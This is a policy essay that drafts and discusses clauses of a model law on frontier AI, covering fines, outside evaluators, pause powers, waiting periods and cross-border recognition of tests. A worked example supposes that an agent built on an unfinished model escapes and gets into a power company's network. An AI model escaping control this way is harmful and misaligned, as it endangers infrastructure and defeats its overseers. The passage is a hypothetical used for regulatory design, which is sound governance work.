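The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. Anthropic's June proposal, like the EU's rules, linked penalties to global revenue, and it raised them for repeated violations.

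Karpf makes a related point about the independent monitors that Anthropic has invited in, which Amodei compares to bank supervisors. Supervisors influence banks because a government can impose serious penalties, and a monitor without that backing can only publish or leave.

An authority with strong powers could itself do harm. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn against creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. If three developers paid most of the Authority's budget, it might hesitate to fine them, so the money should come from general taxation. The Authority could also have powers in law but too few staff to use them. Clause 7 mentions staff for this reason, but peer reviewers would still have to check that they have been hired.

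> **Clause 8.** Every [January], the Authority must review the numbers in this Act and publish its reasons for keeping or changing them. Part Two expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The nearest precedent for the review is California's yearly recommendations, and the five-year period comes from Finke's proposed agreement. The enacting states should agree on one month for the review, because if each chose its own, two laws that matched in January could differ by June. The expiry date carries a different risk. If a legislature is deadlocked, the limits could lapse without it ever deciding that they were unnecessary.

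### Outside evaluation and the power to stop

> **Clause 9.** An evaluator licensed by the Authority must test the model before in-house use and again before release, with the same access as the developer's safety staff. The Authority chooses and pays the evaluator.

Illinois's yearly audits come closest to this clause. The clause is optional here because California's legislators added an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Amodei's June essay named cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as subjects to test, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

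There may be nobody qualified to do the testing. The EU's code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find adequate experts, so a shortage of evaluators would let developers avoid it. ARI proposes a better solution, in which government tests the models itself until a private market develops and then approves any private evaluators.

Access could also fall short of what the clause requires. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, but Zvi reports that the evaluators have not received all of it because the companies have intellectual property to protect. The guide should list the systems and records that an evaluator must see.

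> **Clause 10.** If the Authority finds, under its published criteria, that a model poses an unacceptable risk, it may order the developer to pause training, in-house use or release for up to [90] days. The Authority must give written reasons, and a court must hear any appeal within [14] days.

Amodei would give government this power over releases and internal work, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. ARI wants a similar procedure for deployment. The US government acted without one in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

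State legislatures have mostly avoided such powers, but Wiblin sees signs that two-thirds of Congress might support a "kill switch" for shutting models down. If so, part of Clause 10 could eventually move into the core.

The criteria for blocking a model are the hardest part to draft. Amodei would block a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, and have a qualified agency set the thresholds. Diario TI notes that his outline gives no figures. Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

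A cap on computing has an advantage between states that distrust each other, because inspectors can measure chip use more easily than they can judge whether safety has kept up. But it could stop harmless research and miss a dangerous method that needs little computing. Lifland expects judgments to be disputed whatever the criteria, but still prefers a government's judgment to a company's assessment of itself. The appeal in Clause 10 makes a bad decision easier to correct, though few judges will know enough to overrule the Authority's engineers.

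A legal order also avoids a problem with voluntary restraint. Huijts warns that companies that agree among themselves to slow down could breach EU competition law, especially if the agreement keeps out new rivals.

> **Clause 11.** For [at least 60] days after finishing a significantly more capable model, the developer may use it on later frontier models only for safety research.

Amodei's outline suggests a speed limit in the form of a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland modelled the effect, generously assuming that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which if continued would delay these milestones by about two weeks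 and four weeks respectively. The estimates are very uncertain, but a two-month delay would do little for researchers who think they need years.

A company could easily break clause 11 unnoticed. An engineer who asks the new model for help with its successor leaves no trace outside the company. Much safety research also makes models more capable. Enforcement would depend on the embedded evaluators and on whistleblowers.

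### Accepting other countries' tests

> **Clause 12.** The Authority must accept test results from another enacting state if the evaluator used the common methods and shares the full results. The Authority may draw its own conclusions from those results, and may act immediately in an emergency.

Chemical regulation offers a good precedent. In 1981 OECD governments agreed to accept one another's safety data if the laboratories followed common test methods and quality rules. Each government still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe. Clause 12 likewise separates test results from the decision about safety, so a country need not trust a foreign regulator's judgment. Caputo and colleagues suggest a network of evaluators and regulators that give one another such assurances, and point out that no single state can create one.

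A developer might choose the most lenient evaluator, though the requirement to share full results would help others notice this. National security could be a bigger obstacle. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 barred anyone without American citizenship from using two of the company's models. A British evaluator could not have tested either model, whatever the two countries' laws provided.

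### Conditional commencement

> **Clause 13.** The power in Clause 10 to pause training and in-house use, and the whole of Clause 11, take effect 60 days after the review panel certifies that [the named host states] have enacted them. An enactment counts even if this same condition has kept it from taking effect. If the panel withdraws a certificate, these provisions lapse [90] days later.

The condition applies only to provisions that would slow a country's own developers while foreign rivals continued, so a country isn't disadvantaged by enacting the law first. All other provisions take effect as soon as a country enacts the law. The panel would consist of enacting states, and the state under review would have no vote.

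American states have used similar triggers in interstate compacts, which are agreements that each legislature passes as law. The Nurse Licensure Compact lets nurses work across state lines. Its current version was to take effect once 26 states joined or at the end of 2018, whichever came first, and the 26th joined in 2017. The National Popular Vote compact would give the presidency to the winner of the nationwide vote once states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined. Maryland joined first, in 2007, but the compact had still not taken effect 17 years later.

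A compact is also a contract, which the US Supreme Court can enforce against a state. Clause 13 creates no contract between countries, so it is closer to an ordinary statute that takes effect only when a set condition is met. In 2013 Connecticut passed a law on labelling genetically modified food, to take effect only after four other states, including a neighbour, had passed similar laws. Too few did, and Congress overrode state labelling laws in 2016.

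Maine had more success with banking in the 1970s. It opened its market to banks from any state that would admit Maine's banks in return. No state took up the offer until 1982, but within ten years almost every state had a similar law. Banks lobbied for these laws because they wanted to expand. AI developers would have no such reason to lobby for a limit on their own training.

The second sentence of Clause 13 prevents a deadlock. If each law took effect only once the other was in force, neither could start. The nurses' compact had a fallback date, but a fallback date here would defeat the purpose, because the limits would then bind a country whose rival had done nothing. Naming the host states gives each of them a veto, as in the nuclear test ban treaty, but a simple count of adopters could bring the limits into force without one of the two countries that matter most.

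### One developer, three states

Suppose a developer employs engineers in state A, trains a model on rented chips in state B and sells it in state C. The training run takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A and C have enacted the whole text, but B has enacted only the core. A and B are the named host states in Clause 13.

| Stage | A: engineers | B: chips | C: customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | Notice and risk assessment | Notice from the developer and the chip owner, and risk assessment | Nothing |
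| **During training** | Incident reports, security and whistleblower protection | The same | Nothing |
| **In-house use** | New risk assessment and outside evaluation | New risk assessment | Nothing |
| **Release** | Outside evaluation and power to block | No power to block | Outside evaluation and power to block |

Halfway through the training run, an agent based on the unfinished model escapes and gets into a power company's network in B. The regulators in A and B both know within 72 hours, but neither can stop the training. A's power to pause it is inactive because B has not enacted Part Two. B's regulator never had that power, though it can fine the developer if the developer's security was poor.

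When the developer finishes the model, A's evaluator tests it before the engineers use it and finds it dangerous. A blocks the release, and C accepts A's results under Clause 12 and blocks sales. But the engineers can still use the model to build its successor, because Clause 11 is also dormant. The gap therefore covers training and in-house use, even though all three countries faithfully enacted the parts they chose.

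A could close some of the gap by bringing its pause power into force without waiting for B. A's pause order would bind the engineers and their employer, but the company could have a subsidiary in B finish the training run, and the chip owner in B would have no duty to obey A. C could refuse to admit any model not trained under the full text, but that would work only if the developer valued C's customers more than finishing the run.

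The automatic stay in the insolvency model law suggests a better remedy. A similar clause in the core could require B's courts to enforce, for 30 days, a pause order from A, the developer's home state. B would not have to judge the AI model. B might still refuse to accept the clause, because A could misuse pause orders to draw business away from B's data centres. B's courts would therefore need a narrow ground for rejecting the orders.

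### What carries over from trade and finance

| Feature | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to enactment | Yes | Ministries need each choice explained, and drafters can revise the guide without new laws |
| Fixed wording with limited blanks | Yes | Courts and regulators differ between countries, but developers' duties can be the same |
| Optional chapters | Yes | Countries can start reporting incidents while they argue about limits |
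| Definitions that avoid naming a technology | With changes | The law must identify the models it covers, so it needs a number and someone who can change it |
| Public list of enactments | With changes | One empty law in a host state can defeat the purpose, so a panel should check each law before listing it |
| Recognition of foreign decisions | With changes | Countries can share test results but will want their own verdict on safety |
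| Published case reports | With changes | Full decisions may contain trade secrets or describe dangerous capabilities |
| Peer review that grades results | With changes | A regulator may have only a few companies and no prosecutions, so reviewers need technical evidence |
| Pressure through market access | With changes | It can secure tests and audits but is weak against training limits and the two leading powers |
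| Revision by consensus over several years | No | Thresholds go out of date within months |
| Success measured by the number of adopters | No | Only a few countries host frontier developers |
| Difficult subjects left for a later text | No | The missing part may be the one that would have prevented a disaster |
| Reliance on private parties to enforce the rules | No | An unpaid creditor has a reason to go to court, but before an AI disaster there may be no victim to sue |
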